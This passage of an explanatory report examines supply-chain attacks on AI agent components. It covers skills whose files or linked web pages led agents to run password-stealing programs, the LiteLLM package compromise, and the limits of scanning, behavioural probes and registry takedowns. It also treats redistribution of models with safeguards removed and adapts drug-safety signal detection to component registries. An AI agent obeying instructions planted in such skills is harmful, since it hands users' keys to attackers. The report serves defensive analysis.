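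Constantin (2026) points out in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill contained no malicious code of its own. AIR only had to change the web page, so a registry that compared the skill's content hash every hour would have detected no change. AIR estimates that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace.

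In the second case, which became public in August, an attacker changed the skills themselves. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker copied a popular set of skills under a similar name. The copies were on skills.sh by 5 July and were harmless at first. On 11 July the attacker added installation instructions that led agents to run a program that steals passwords and keys. The skills were among the registry's trending items that day. The companies hosting them removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs.

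By then the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole set. The number of victims is unknown, because the total includes repeated installs and separately counts skills that people often install together. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that users still had to delete their copies by hand.

A new scan on 11 July could have caught the change if it had covered every file. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and the harmful command was in a second document that agents opened only when they needed to install the software. The attacker had also put malicious code elsewhere in the same repository on 6 July, which would not have changed a hash of the skill folders alone.

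### What each remedy catches

The main remedies are to keep using a tested version, to recheck a component when its hash changes, to recheck everything at regular intervals, and to test behaviour directly. None of them deals with every kind of drift.

| Change | Pinning a version | Recheck on a new hash | Full sweep of listings and files | Behavioural probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text in a skill's files | Blocks it | Yes | At the next sweep | If a test task triggers it |
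| New text on a web page that a skill uses | No | No | Only if the sweep follows links | If a test task triggers it |
| Listed endpoint moves to another host | Only if the user's software also pins the host | Yes | At the next sweep | If the answers differ |
| New program at the same address | No | No | No | If the answers differ |
| New library after reinstallation | Only if the user pins libraries too | No | No | If the answers differ |

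*Pinning* means the user's software keeps one exact version of a component until somebody approves another. It would have protected people who installed the copied skills before 11 July, but anyone who installed them later would have pinned the malicious version. A pinned component also gets no fixes, so somebody still has to follow its updates and decide which to accept. For remote servers, Kraishan recommends that the user's software remember the host and warn the user when it changes. Based on his figures, most of these warnings would probably be about harmless moves.

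Rechecking a component whenever its hash changes lets users receive updates without relying on an old review. Badhe and Tiwari propose treating each new version of a skill as a new submission, with fresh checks of its source, dependencies and permissions. Checking only what has changed takes far less work than repeatedly checking everything. In the last 30 days of Bharti's study, an average of 38.7 descriptions changed per day in a registry of 18,966 servers. At one minute each, a person could reread the changed descriptions in about 40 minutes a day.

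Descriptions are easier to check than code. At Bharti's median rate, about 280 records a day changed in some way, usually without a new description. If each change needed ten minutes of code review, the registry would need about six full-time reviewers, and they would still miss any program that changed without a new record.

A full sweep is a useful backup for this system. If a registry with *N* servers spreads a sweep evenly over *C* days, it rechecks *N*/*C* servers a day. A changed description waits *C*/2 days on average for its recheck, so at 38.7 changes a day, about 38.7 × *C*/2 changed descriptions are waiting to be rechecked at any time.

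| Schedule for 18,966 servers | Rechecks per day | Descriptions awaiting a recheck |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as a description's hash changes | 39 | Almost none |
| Full sweep every week | 2,709 | About 135 |
| Full sweep every 30 days | 632 | About 580 |

The last column is slightly too high, because some servers change their description again before the sweep reaches them. A weekly sweep takes about 70 rechecks for every change it finds. Combining hash checks with a monthly sweep takes about 670 rechecks a day, a quarter as many as the weekly sweep, and leaves fewer outdated reviews. If the registry really had 78,140 listings by December and they changed at the same rate, the combined approach would take about 160 hash-triggered rechecks a day, plus about 2,600 a day for the monthly sweep.

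The backup sweep is necessary partly because monitoring systems make mistakes. Bharti also runs a scanner, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts were for descriptions no longer in the registry. In 368 cases, the maker had changed the description after the scan. In the other 379, the scanner had read an old copy of the registry, so the verdict was already out of date when it was issued. A sweep also applies the scanner's latest rules to unchanged components, which a hash comparison would never select.

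Of these remedies, only behavioural probes can detect a new program at an unchanged address. In the system Chen and colleagues built, a tester first sends a trusted tool up to 512 valid requests and saves the answers. Later, the system sends the tool a random selection of the same requests and compares the new answers with the saved ones, ignoring details that normally vary, such as the time. If the answers differ too much, the system refuses to use the tool.

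The selection has to be secret, or an attacker could answer the known requests correctly and change only the others. Suppose the original tool always answers a given request the same way, and its replacement gives the right answer to a share *ρ* of possible requests. The chance that at least one of *m* random probes exposes the replacement is 1 − *ρ*^*m*. With 32 probes, that chance is 81% if the replacement is wrong on 5% of requests, but only 3% if it is wrong on 0.1%. Even 512 probes would raise the 3% to just 40%.

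Chen and colleagues tried this on an agent with 16 tasks, after replacing the servers it used with altered versions that returned some wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without probes and in 9 with the full set of probes. The system refused none of the unaltered tools. The remaining errors came from two tools whose faults no probe triggered. The agent had a perfect score on the benchmark's measure of task success with and without the wrong values, so monitoring task success alone would not have revealed the problem.

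The protection took 126,428 probe requests for the 16 tasks. A version that looked for exact matches needed only 8,412 and did about as well, but exact matching suits only tools whose answers rarely vary. It was less effective on the 59 published tools, where it flagged three of the seven that had changed and one unchanged tool because of a timeout. Probing tools that send messages or delete files is risky unless the tester can run them in isolation.

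The accounting firm's technician could pin the versions of the calendar server and its libraries, and have the agent hold back each new version of the invoice skill until she has read what changed. She could also request the same twenty closed accounts from the client-records server every morning and compare the answers with September's. A difference would mean that something had changed. The answers would still match, though, if the start-up's new program returned the right records but also sent copies to someone else.

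## Removing a harmful component and its copies

A registry can stop offering a harmful component within minutes of deciding to, but by then people may have installed it and other sites may have copied it. The harm depends on how long the component was available and on whether anyone can reach the copies.

### The availability window

The *availability window* of a harmful version runs from its publication until users can no longer install it. It has three parts:

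availability window = time to first report + time to decision + time to removal

The time to first report ends when somebody warns the registry. The registry then has to decide whether the warning is right and carry out its decision. Better scanning shortens the time to first report, while more staff or automatic rules speed up the response.

A registry can act quickly on a report after hosting the harmful component for months. The Daily Swig's *Two packages lay undiscovered for 10 months* describes dpp-client, a malicious package uploaded in February 2021 to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. PyPI removed it on 13 December, the day a researcher reported it, after more than 10,000 downloads. Similarly, the password-stealing skills on skills.sh in July 2026 were harmful for 22 days, and the hosting companies' response took less than 12 hours of that.

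In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) reports that it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24. The slowest took four days. These times are measured from when PyPI receives a report, so dpp-client would have counted as a success. The percentages also count every report equally, although a four-hour delay does far more damage when a package has a thousand installs a minute than when hardly anyone uses it.

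Most of the delay seems to come from waiting for a person. According to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the year to August 2024, over 95% of the issues that staff resolved within a day took less than a minute of work. But PyPI had no round-the-clock response team, and one report that arrived over the Fourth of July weekend waited just over four days. The workload has since grown. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference.

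### Five ways to withdraw a component

People often say that a registry has "taken down" a component, which can mean any of several actions.

| Action | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The registry blocks new installs while it investigates, and can reverse the block | Installed copies and copies on other sites |
| Delisting | The registry stops showing the component | The same copies, and often the registry's own files at their direct addresses |
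| Deletion | The registry erases its files | Installed copies and copies on other sites |
| Revocation | Someone cancels a signature, key or permission that the component needs | Any use that doesn't depend on it |
| Recall | Someone disables, removes or replaces installed copies | Copies out of reach, and harm already done |

Until 2024, PyPI's main response to malware was to remove the whole project from its database, which was very hard to undo. A mistake could destroy an honest project's history. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes quarantine as a reversible alternative. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects, cleared one and removed the others. The cleared project had broken a rule against deliberately unreadable code, and its owner corrected the violation. Administrators apparently quarantined few projects by mistake, though the count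 excludes harmful projects they wrongly left unblocked.

*PEP 792* (Woodruff and Tuesca, 2025), a standard for Python registries, requires a registry to refuse new uploads to a quarantined project and to offer none of its files. Quarantine is stricter than *yanking*, which hides one version from ordinary installs but leaves it available to people who have pinned it. Quarantine also covers every version of a project, including the safe ones. PyPI's developers had considered blocking single versions but put this off because an established project with one malicious release seemed rare.

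Quarantine can also start without staff action. In 2024, PyPI planned to require reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. Requiring a second report makes it harder for one person to block a competitor's package, but it also leaves a reported package available until the second report arrives.

### Two and a half hours of LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM is a Python library that programs use to call language models from different companies. The attackers had obtained a key for publishing it after breaking into Trivy, a security scanner that the project used.

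PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes after that. The total, before rounding, was 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI does not separate the time to decision from the time to removal. The usual install rate gives a rough idea of how many people could have received the malware:

1. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute.
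2. In 152 minutes, that makes about 258,000 installs.
3. PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which is 46% of the estimate.

The other installs were mostly of older versions that users had pinned. PyPI puts the unpinned share at 40–50%, in line with this calculation.

A faster decision would have prevented less than half of the downloads. If the downloads came at an even rate of about 783 a minute, some 62,000 happened before anyone reported the problem. The first report could easily have come later. FutureSearch, the company that made the report, explains in *LiteLLM Hack* that one of the malicious versions had a bug that made it keep starting new copies of itself, which made the attack visible. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for days.

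Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and runs the servers that delivered the files. LiteLLM also used a longer period in its advice, asking anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

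Neither download count shows how many victims there were, because automated build systems may download the same package many times a day. According to FutureSearch, one of the two malicious versions ran during installation, but the other, which accounted for 14,532 of the 46,996 downloads, ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. But a single download onto a company's build system could expose keys that the whole company uses.

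FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that use LiteLLM directly would have accepted a malicious version. This share is much higher than 46% because it counts packages, not installs. Someone installing one of those packages may still receive an older LiteLLM because their project has a lock file, which lists the exact versions it uses.

The quarantine blocked uncompromised versions of LiteLLM as well as the malicious ones. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a running log of the attack, PyPI had lifted the quarantine by 20:15 UTC. By PyPI's timing, it had then lasted about seven hours, during which people would normally have installed the library about 700,000 times. Some of those installs probably succeeded from saved copies, but many users must have been unable to get an uncompromised version.

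The same break-in at Trivy also led to malicious releases of telnyx, a library for a phone and messaging service. Trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload and 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. The manual quarantine of LiteLLM came 1 hour 12 minutes after the first report. Two cases are too few to compare the two methods, but an automatic quarantine cannot start until the reports it requires have arrived.

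### Waiting before installing a new version

A *cooldown* is a setting that makes a user's software ignore any version younger than a chosen age, such as three days. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to software projects, has offered one since July 2025, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). A three-day cooldown would have made a LiteLLM user's software ignore the malicious versions until long after PyPI had blocked them.

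William Woodruff, who co-wrote the quarantine standard, argued for cooldowns in general in November 2025. He examined ten attacks, and Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that eight of them had windows of under a week. Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or two would cut exposure by 80–90%. But his sample consisted of prominent, discovered attacks, so it may under-represent longer-lasting ones. A week's wait would not have helped against dpp-client, or against the skills that stayed harmful on skills.sh for 22 days.

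The main objection to waiting is that somebody has to install a new release first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, the programmer Cal Paterson argues that people who wait rely on others to get hacked and raise the alarm. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports Woodruff's reply that people who wait rely instead on security companies, which scan new releases because finding malware is good for business.

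The two March attacks give each side some support. Trusted reporters prompted the telnyx quarantine, as Woodruff would expect. But a bug in the running malware exposed the LiteLLM attack, so somebody had to install it before the attack was discovered, and PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users.

How much cooldowns help depends on which kind of discovery is more common. Suppose only people who install a version can discover the malware, and each download is equally likely to lead to a report. If 90% of those who downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions had waited, it would have taken 13 hours instead of 79 minutes to reach the 62,000 downloads that came before the first report. Roughly 6,000 more would have followed while PyPI responded. The total would have been about 68,000 downloads instead of 119,000, or 43% fewer.

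If 99% had waited to install, the first report would have taken five and a half days, and a three-day cooldown would have ended before then. Scanners change this result because they can find malware no matter how few people install it. If a scanner had raised the alarm after 79 minutes, a 90% cut in early installs would have reduced the total by 90%, to about 12,000.

Paterson prefers an *upload queue*, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before offering it to anyone. During that time, scanners could examine the release and volunteers could try it. The registry could also notify the project's maintainers, who would recognize a release that none of them had made. The Debian operating system already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. ClawHub's rule that a release must pass security checks before anyone can install it works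 like a very short upload queue. Paterson thinks queues are even more important for agent skills, because an agent treats a text file as instructions.

Delaying releases also delays urgent repairs, so Dependabot ignores its cooldown for security updates by default, and Paterson suggests that companies could pay for a faster review. An attacker may avoid the delay by passing off a malicious release as an urgent repair. Delays also don't help if the harm comes from something outside the release, such as the web page that the security firm AIR replaced after people had installed its test skill.

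For the accounting firm, a cooldown is most useful on the calendar server, because the agent starts the server's newest version each morning. If a harmful version is available for 152 minutes at a random time of day, the chance that the agent's daily start falls in that period is 152/1,440, or about 11%. If the version stays available for a day or more, the agent will fetch it. A three-day cooldown would prevent the agent from fetching it in either case, as long as somebody else discovers the problem before the three days end.

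### ClawHavoc and the removal of a whole campaign

Attackers took over LiteLLM, a trusted package. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers instead uploaded new skills of their own to ClawHub. The first count was 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12% of the registry. At that rate, a user who picked five skills at random would have had a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

To remove a campaign like this, the registry has to find every listing and every account behind them, while the attacker can keep uploading new versions under new names. ClawHub added scanning in February 2026 because of the attack, but between then and May, Unit 42 found two unblocked skills that closely resembled the campaign's.

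These dates are too coarse to divide the window into report, decision and removal, which PyPI's records make possible for LiteLLM. They do show that a campaign can outlast its first listings. A registry that measures only how quickly it removes each reported skill could score well while the same attack continues under other names.

### Why a removed package can still install

*Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes a test of what happens after a package is removed. Kamil Mankowski uploaded a harmless package to PyPI's test site, added it to a project and then removed it from the site. An ordinary install failed. But when he used uv, a Python package installer, with the project's lock file, the removed package installed without any warning.

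uv could still install the removed package because PyPI had taken it off its index but kept the files, and uv's lock file contains their direct addresses. Of the four installers Mankowski tried, only uv skipped the index. An attacker could upload a malicious package, remove it before scanners notice, and leave its address in a project's lock file. Mankowski suspects that few real projects depend on removed packages, but he found one removed version of a legitimate package, umap, that still had more than 1,000 downloads in early 2026, about two months after its author removed it.

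Packages for the programming language Go last even longer. Most Go software downloads its packages through a proxy, a server that permanently keeps a copy of each version so that old programs can be rebuilt. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, traced 2,289 malicious versions from one campaign. By June 2025, the GitHub repositories behind 74 of them had disappeared, but the proxy still delivered all 74 in July.

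Bae and Yagemann also report that at least 99.4% of 1,586 versions whose repositories had disappeared by August were available from the proxy. This larger figure is weaker evidence, because they downloaded the files in July, when some of the repositories may still have existed. After they reported the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 of the versions on the proxy. Skills can also remain available after their source is deleted. The expenses skill in the accounting firm's agent came from an aggregator, so deleting the author's repository would leave the aggregator's copy in place.

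People and programs also keep trying to download deleted packages. DevClass' *PyPi repository vulnerable to deleted package hijack, say researchers* describes an experiment in which researchers uploaded empty packages under the names of some deleted ones. The empty packages had nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. Language models add to this demand. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that current models still suggest at least 23 names of packages that registries had removed as malware.

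A registry can prevent harm from such requests by never letting anyone reuse a removed package's name. PyPI normally does this when it removes malware, but not when owners remove their own packages, which is how a stranger was able to take over the name umap.

### Malicious packages on mirrors

A mirror is a server that copies a registry so nearby users can download packages faster. Universities and technology companies in China run several mirrors of PyPI. New packages reach them automatically, but removals may not. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that some mirroring methods do not copy deletions, and *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that PyPI sent mirrors no formal notice when it removed malware.

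*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on six mirrors, with over 200,000 downloads. The package count is too high because it includes some packages twice. According to IntelliRadar's website, the Douban mirror redirects to Tencent's, and Beijing Foreign Studies University's to Tsinghua University's. Without the two redirecting mirrors, the total falls from 4,520 to 2,267. Even that may count many packages twice, since Tencent and Tsinghua could hold the same ones. The download count may also include downloads from before PyPI removed the packages.

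The mirrors run by Aliyun and Huawei had only three malicious packages between them, so a mirror can keep up with removals. Tencent and Tsinghua deleted their malicious packages after the researchers contacted them. In August 2025, PyPI (2025) began publishing each project's status in a form that mirrors and installers can read automatically. A mirror that checks this status can now block quarantined projects without waiting for an email, but PyPI cannot force mirrors to do so.

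### Reaching installed copies

The measures described so far affect only new downloads. On Android phones, Google can also recall installed apps through Play Protect, the scanner that comes with its app store. When Play Protect identifies a harmful app, it can warn the owner, disable the app or remove it, even if the app came from outside the store. This works because Play Protect is already on the phone, has authority over other apps and regularly receives new information from Google. It can't reach phones without Google's software, and owners can switch it off.

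Agent skills have no universal recall system. After the attack on skills.sh, users had to delete their copies by hand. An agent's maker could build a recall system, because the agent has to read a skill's files before it can follow them. At each start, the agent could compare the hash of every installed skill with a list of withdrawn ones and refuse to load any that matched. An attacker could evade this check by changing a single character and uploading the skill again, but the check would still block copies that people had already installed. Whoever controlled the list could also switch off tools in thousands of businesses at once, even by mistake.

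Remote servers are the easiest components to recall if their makers cooperate. The start-up that runs the accounting firm's client-records server could repair it or shut it down for every customer at once. If the start-up were the attacker, a registry could remove the server's listing, but the firm's agent would keep using the address it had saved. The firm could still revoke the server's access to its data.

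Recalling a component also doesn't undo what it has done. The keys that the LiteLLM malware stole remained valid until their owners replaced them. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen, but each user had to find out that they were affected and replace those passwords and keys themselves.

### Copies of models without safeguards

Open-weight models are the hardest components to recall. A downloaded model is a set of files that works without an internet connection, and no program on the user's computer checks whether the model's maker has withdrawn it. Converting the files to another format changes their hashes, so even a list of withdrawn models' hashes would miss many copies.

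The clearest evidence of how such copies spread concerns models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, not those that lost some safety through ordinary fine-tuning. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a September study by 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The compressed copies can run on an ordinary computer, so they are often more useful than the originals.

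The copies are unevenly spread. About 1,800 of them are copies of one maker's 192 originals, an average of more than nine per original. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted all the search results into originals, copies and other categories, and nobody measured its error rate.

Many of these models are also available outside Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face and found 33% of them on five other platforms as well. Its definition is broader than that of 10a Labs because it includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that developers build on. According to the paper, Hugging Face acts against such models only when users report them, so a model that nobody reports can stay up indefinitely.

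### Whether a few redistributors offer a point of control

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers of these models, most of whom published only one, but three of the redistributors, who repackage other people's models, made 52% of all the copies. The study concludes that action against a few redistributors would affect availability more than similar action against makers.

If Hugging Face closed all three accounts, it would remove 4,205 of the copies that exist today (2,905, 936 and 364 respectively). Closing the accounts of makers with few copies, one by one, would have a much smaller effect. Closing the three accounts would still leave 3,959 copies by other redistributors, along with the originals and whatever people had already downloaded.

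The three accounts would probably be easy to replace. They don't own the models or have special access to them, and much of their work is automated. The study found at least 1,011 redistributors, any of whom could compress the same originals. A large account saves other people time, so closing it would cause some inconvenience, especially for users who don't know how to compress a model themselves.

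The account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, which partly tests how much closing an account achieves. They write that copies of its models remain available elsewhere, but they don't report how many of the 936 they found again. If nearly all of the models were still available from someone else, the concentration of copies would make little difference to removal.

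Closing the accounts would also remove many harmless models. The redistributor with 364 copies has published more than 26,000 models, so by these counts only about 1.4% of them lack safeguards. The study gives the share as 6%, perhaps because it used a different total, but it is small either way. The largest redistributor takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

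Models without safeguards also have legitimate uses. Security testers need help attacking systems they have permission to test, and novelists may want to write scenes that a cautious model refuses. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. About one in six applications processed documents. These figures are shares of applications and don't measure how much each application is used. A language model again did the sorting.

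Registries that make a model easy to install may have more influence than the accounts that compress it. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama, a program and registry for running models on one's own computer, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Ollama could change that default without closing anyone's account or deleting a file. People who wanted those models could still get them, but fewer developers would use one just because it was the easiest to install.

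The large redistributors would be more useful in correcting accidental faults. Suppose the company that fine-tuned the accounting firm's model discovers that the model gives dangerous answers and publishes a repaired version. The firm runs a volunteer's compressed copy, so it may never hear about the repair. If Hugging Face warned everyone who had published a copy, three accounts could update or label a large share of the affected files. The technician would still have to check for the warning and replace the file herself.

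## Finding harm through reports and usage data

Some harmful components pass every scan and review, and the harm becomes apparent only when many people use them. Suppose a new version of the accounting firm's invoice skill puts the wrong bank details on one invoice in 5,000. The file contains no malicious code, and fifty test tasks would have a 99% chance of missing the fault. A firm that sends 200 invoices a month would encounter it about once in two years and would probably blame a typing mistake. A thousand such firms would together send about 40 wrong invoices a month, but somebody would have to collect the cases to notice that they have a common cause. Drug regulators collect cases this way for medicines on sale, which they call *pharmacovigilance*.

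### Why drug trials miss rare harms

A drug company tests a new medicine on volunteers before a regulator approves it. These studies generally have no more than 3,000 participants (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). They also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug, such as patients who have several illnesses or take several other medicines. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 3,000 participants could still affect up to one user in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that the studies will include no cases, but there would be about 100 cases among a million users.

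Safety problems with medicines often emerge after approval. Slides from the FDA, the US drug regulator, show that 32% of 222 new medicines it approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event. A safety event could be a withdrawal, a new boxed warning on the label or a public safety notice, so the 32% includes medicines that stayed on sale.

### How regulators collect and use reports

After approval, regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports* from people who suspect that a medicine harmed someone. In the United States, doctors and patients may voluntarily report to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass on the reports it receives. In March 2026, the FDA warned Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, about unreported side effects and cited three deaths (PharmTech, 2026).

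A report gives the drug's name, dose and batch number, the dates of treatment, the suspected reaction and any other medicines the patient took. A standard medical vocabulary called MedDRA lets regulators count reports of the same problem together even when doctors describe it in different words. The FDA warns that it has not verified the reports, that the patient's illness or another drug may have caused the event, and that people cannot use the reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

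A *signal* is a pattern in reports or usage data that suggests a possible new harm and calls for investigation. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out what happens to one:

1. **Detection.** Staff or software find the pattern.
2. **Validation.** Reviewers remove duplicate reports, look for other possible causes and check whether the drug's label already mentions the reaction.
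3. **Confirmation.** A designated expert or national regulator decides within 30 days whether the EU's drug-safety committee should examine the signal.
4. **Prioritisation.** The committee decides how urgent it is.
5. **Assessment.** The committee's experts weigh all the evidence, including trials and other studies.
6. **Recommendation.** The committee may call for a new warning, a restriction or a withdrawal, or for nothing at all.

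Four of the six steps come between finding a pattern and acting on it, because most patterns have some innocent explanation.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Large databases receive too many reports for people to study them all, so regulators use statistics to choose which to read closely. One of the simplest is the *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for all other drugs.

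| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* |
| All other drugs | *c* | *d* | *c* + *d* |

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated. A 2026 study of antibiotics, *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, used the same thresholds and added a correction for testing many pairs of drugs and harms at once.

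When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 new drugs in the British database, it produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The other 17%, about 82 signals, needed further study. The known reactions show that the method finds real side effects, but somebody still had to sort through all 481 signals.

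According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of thresholds affects performance more than the choice of statistic. Low thresholds overwhelm staff with false alarms, and high ones delay or prevent the discovery of real adverse reactions.

Suppose a skill registry collects reports in the same way. It has 100 reports about one skill, 20 of which concern lost credentials, such as stolen passwords or access keys. It has 10,000 reports about all its other skills, 200 of which concern lost credentials.

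1. For this skill, the share is 20/100 = 20%.
2. For all other skills, it is 200/10,000 = 2%.
3. The PRR is 20%/2% = 10.

With 20 cases and a chi-squared of about 150, the skill easily passes all three thresholds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6 to 15.1, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The PRR doesn't include the number of installs, so it doesn't show that people who install this skill are ten times as likely to lose their credentials. Suppose the numbers of installs were as follows.

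| | Installs | All reports | Credential reports | Credential reports per 10,000 installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This skill | 200,000 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| All other skills | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |

Users of this skill report lost credentials half as often as other users do, but the PRR is high because they report little else. Conversely, a skill that caused ten times the usual amount of every kind of harm would have a PRR of about 1 for each kind, so none would stand out.

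The PRR also doesn't show that the skill caused the losses. If the skill manages passwords, people who lose one will suspect it. But another skill they installed may have stolen the password, or a news story may have prompted them to report the loss. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that "unjustified alarm" can follow when researchers use such ratios to infer causes, calculate rates or rank drugs by risk.

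A big attack can also hide a smaller one. If a separate campaign added 1,800 credential reports about other skills, credential reports would rise from 2% to 17% of the comparison group, and this skill's PRR would fall from 10 to 1.2. The registry would have to exclude the known campaign's reports from the comparison group to detect the signal again.

### Looking for harm in existing records

In *active surveillance*, investigators search existing records instead of waiting for complaints. The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and health records. These records also cover people who took a drug and had no trouble, so investigators can calculate a rate of harm and compare it with the rate among users of a different drug.

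In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Drugmakers welcome FDA's GLP-1RA suicide warning removal request*. The reports alone could not show whether the drugs were the cause, because some people have suicidal thoughts whatever they take. The agency therefore combined the results of 91 clinical trials. It also had Sentinel data on 2,243,138 people who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another diabetes medicine. The Medical Letter reports that the GLP-1 users had no higher risk of intentional self-harm.

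In January 2026, the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from these drugs' labels. Clearing the drugs of suspicion had taken two and a half years, even with millions of linked health records.

### What a report about an AI component would need

Balendran and colleagues want to adapt these methods to AI in health care, under the name *algorithmovigilance*, which Embi proposed in 2021. They recommend letting anyone in contact with a system, including patients, report a problem. A report should describe the system's version, its hardware and software, the other systems that influenced its answer and the events that led up to the error. They point out that automatic logs lack much of this context. For example, a study in Thai clinics examined how nurses used the predictions of an AI system for detecting eye disease, and a count of wrong diagnoses would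 not have revealed this.

However, hospitals mostly use AI systems that stay fixed after approval. A population of skills and servers lacks several things that drug surveillance depends on.

| | Medicines | AI components |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Product name and batch number | Copies share names, and users of a remote server often cannot tell which version answered |
| Exposure | Prescriptions and insurance claims | Install counts that include repeats and automated downloads |
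| Stability | Usually the same formula for years | New versions at any time, sometimes without a new number |
| Duty to report | Manufacturers must forward reports | Most makers of skills and servers have none |

Leaving the version out of reports can hide a signal. Suppose one version of a skill has 20 credential reports out of 100, and its earlier, harmless versions have 18 out of 900. The harmful version alone has a PRR of 10. If the reports name only the skill, the combined count is 38 out of 1,000, and the PRR is 1.9, just below the usual threshold.

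Exposure is also hard to establish. If a registry counts repeated installs as separate users and so overestimates the number of users tenfold, the estimated rate of harm will be ten times too low.

The duty to report also works only if a regulator can find the maker. Existing laws on AI incidents cover few of the people who publish skills, and the author of the accounting firm's expenses skill is unknown.

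Testing what caused a problem is safer in software than in medicine. To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop the treatment to see whether the patient recovers, or give the drug again, which can be dangerous. The firm's technician can safely run similar tests by repeating a task in an isolated copy of the agent, removing and restoring one part at a time. Balendran and colleagues recommend this kind of test for AI errors in hospitals. It works well for a fault that appears every time, but if a fault affects one invoice in 5,000, she would need about 15,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. She would therefore still depend on other firms' reports to know where to look.

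### News stories as a substitute for reports

Without a reporting system for AI, researchers often count news stories about incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of these incidents, contained 1,200 in October 2025. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the database's counts reflect real events. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to report mileage every year.

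The database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025, with a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A few incidents that surface years later can raise a mean considerably. For deepfakes, the researchers instead give the median delay since 2021, which was one day. If news of harmful skills took 170 days to arrive, the skills on skills.sh would have been gone for months by then.

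The database had at most four incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Reporting delays don't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to only 0.20 at best.

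The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic:

- no known incidents
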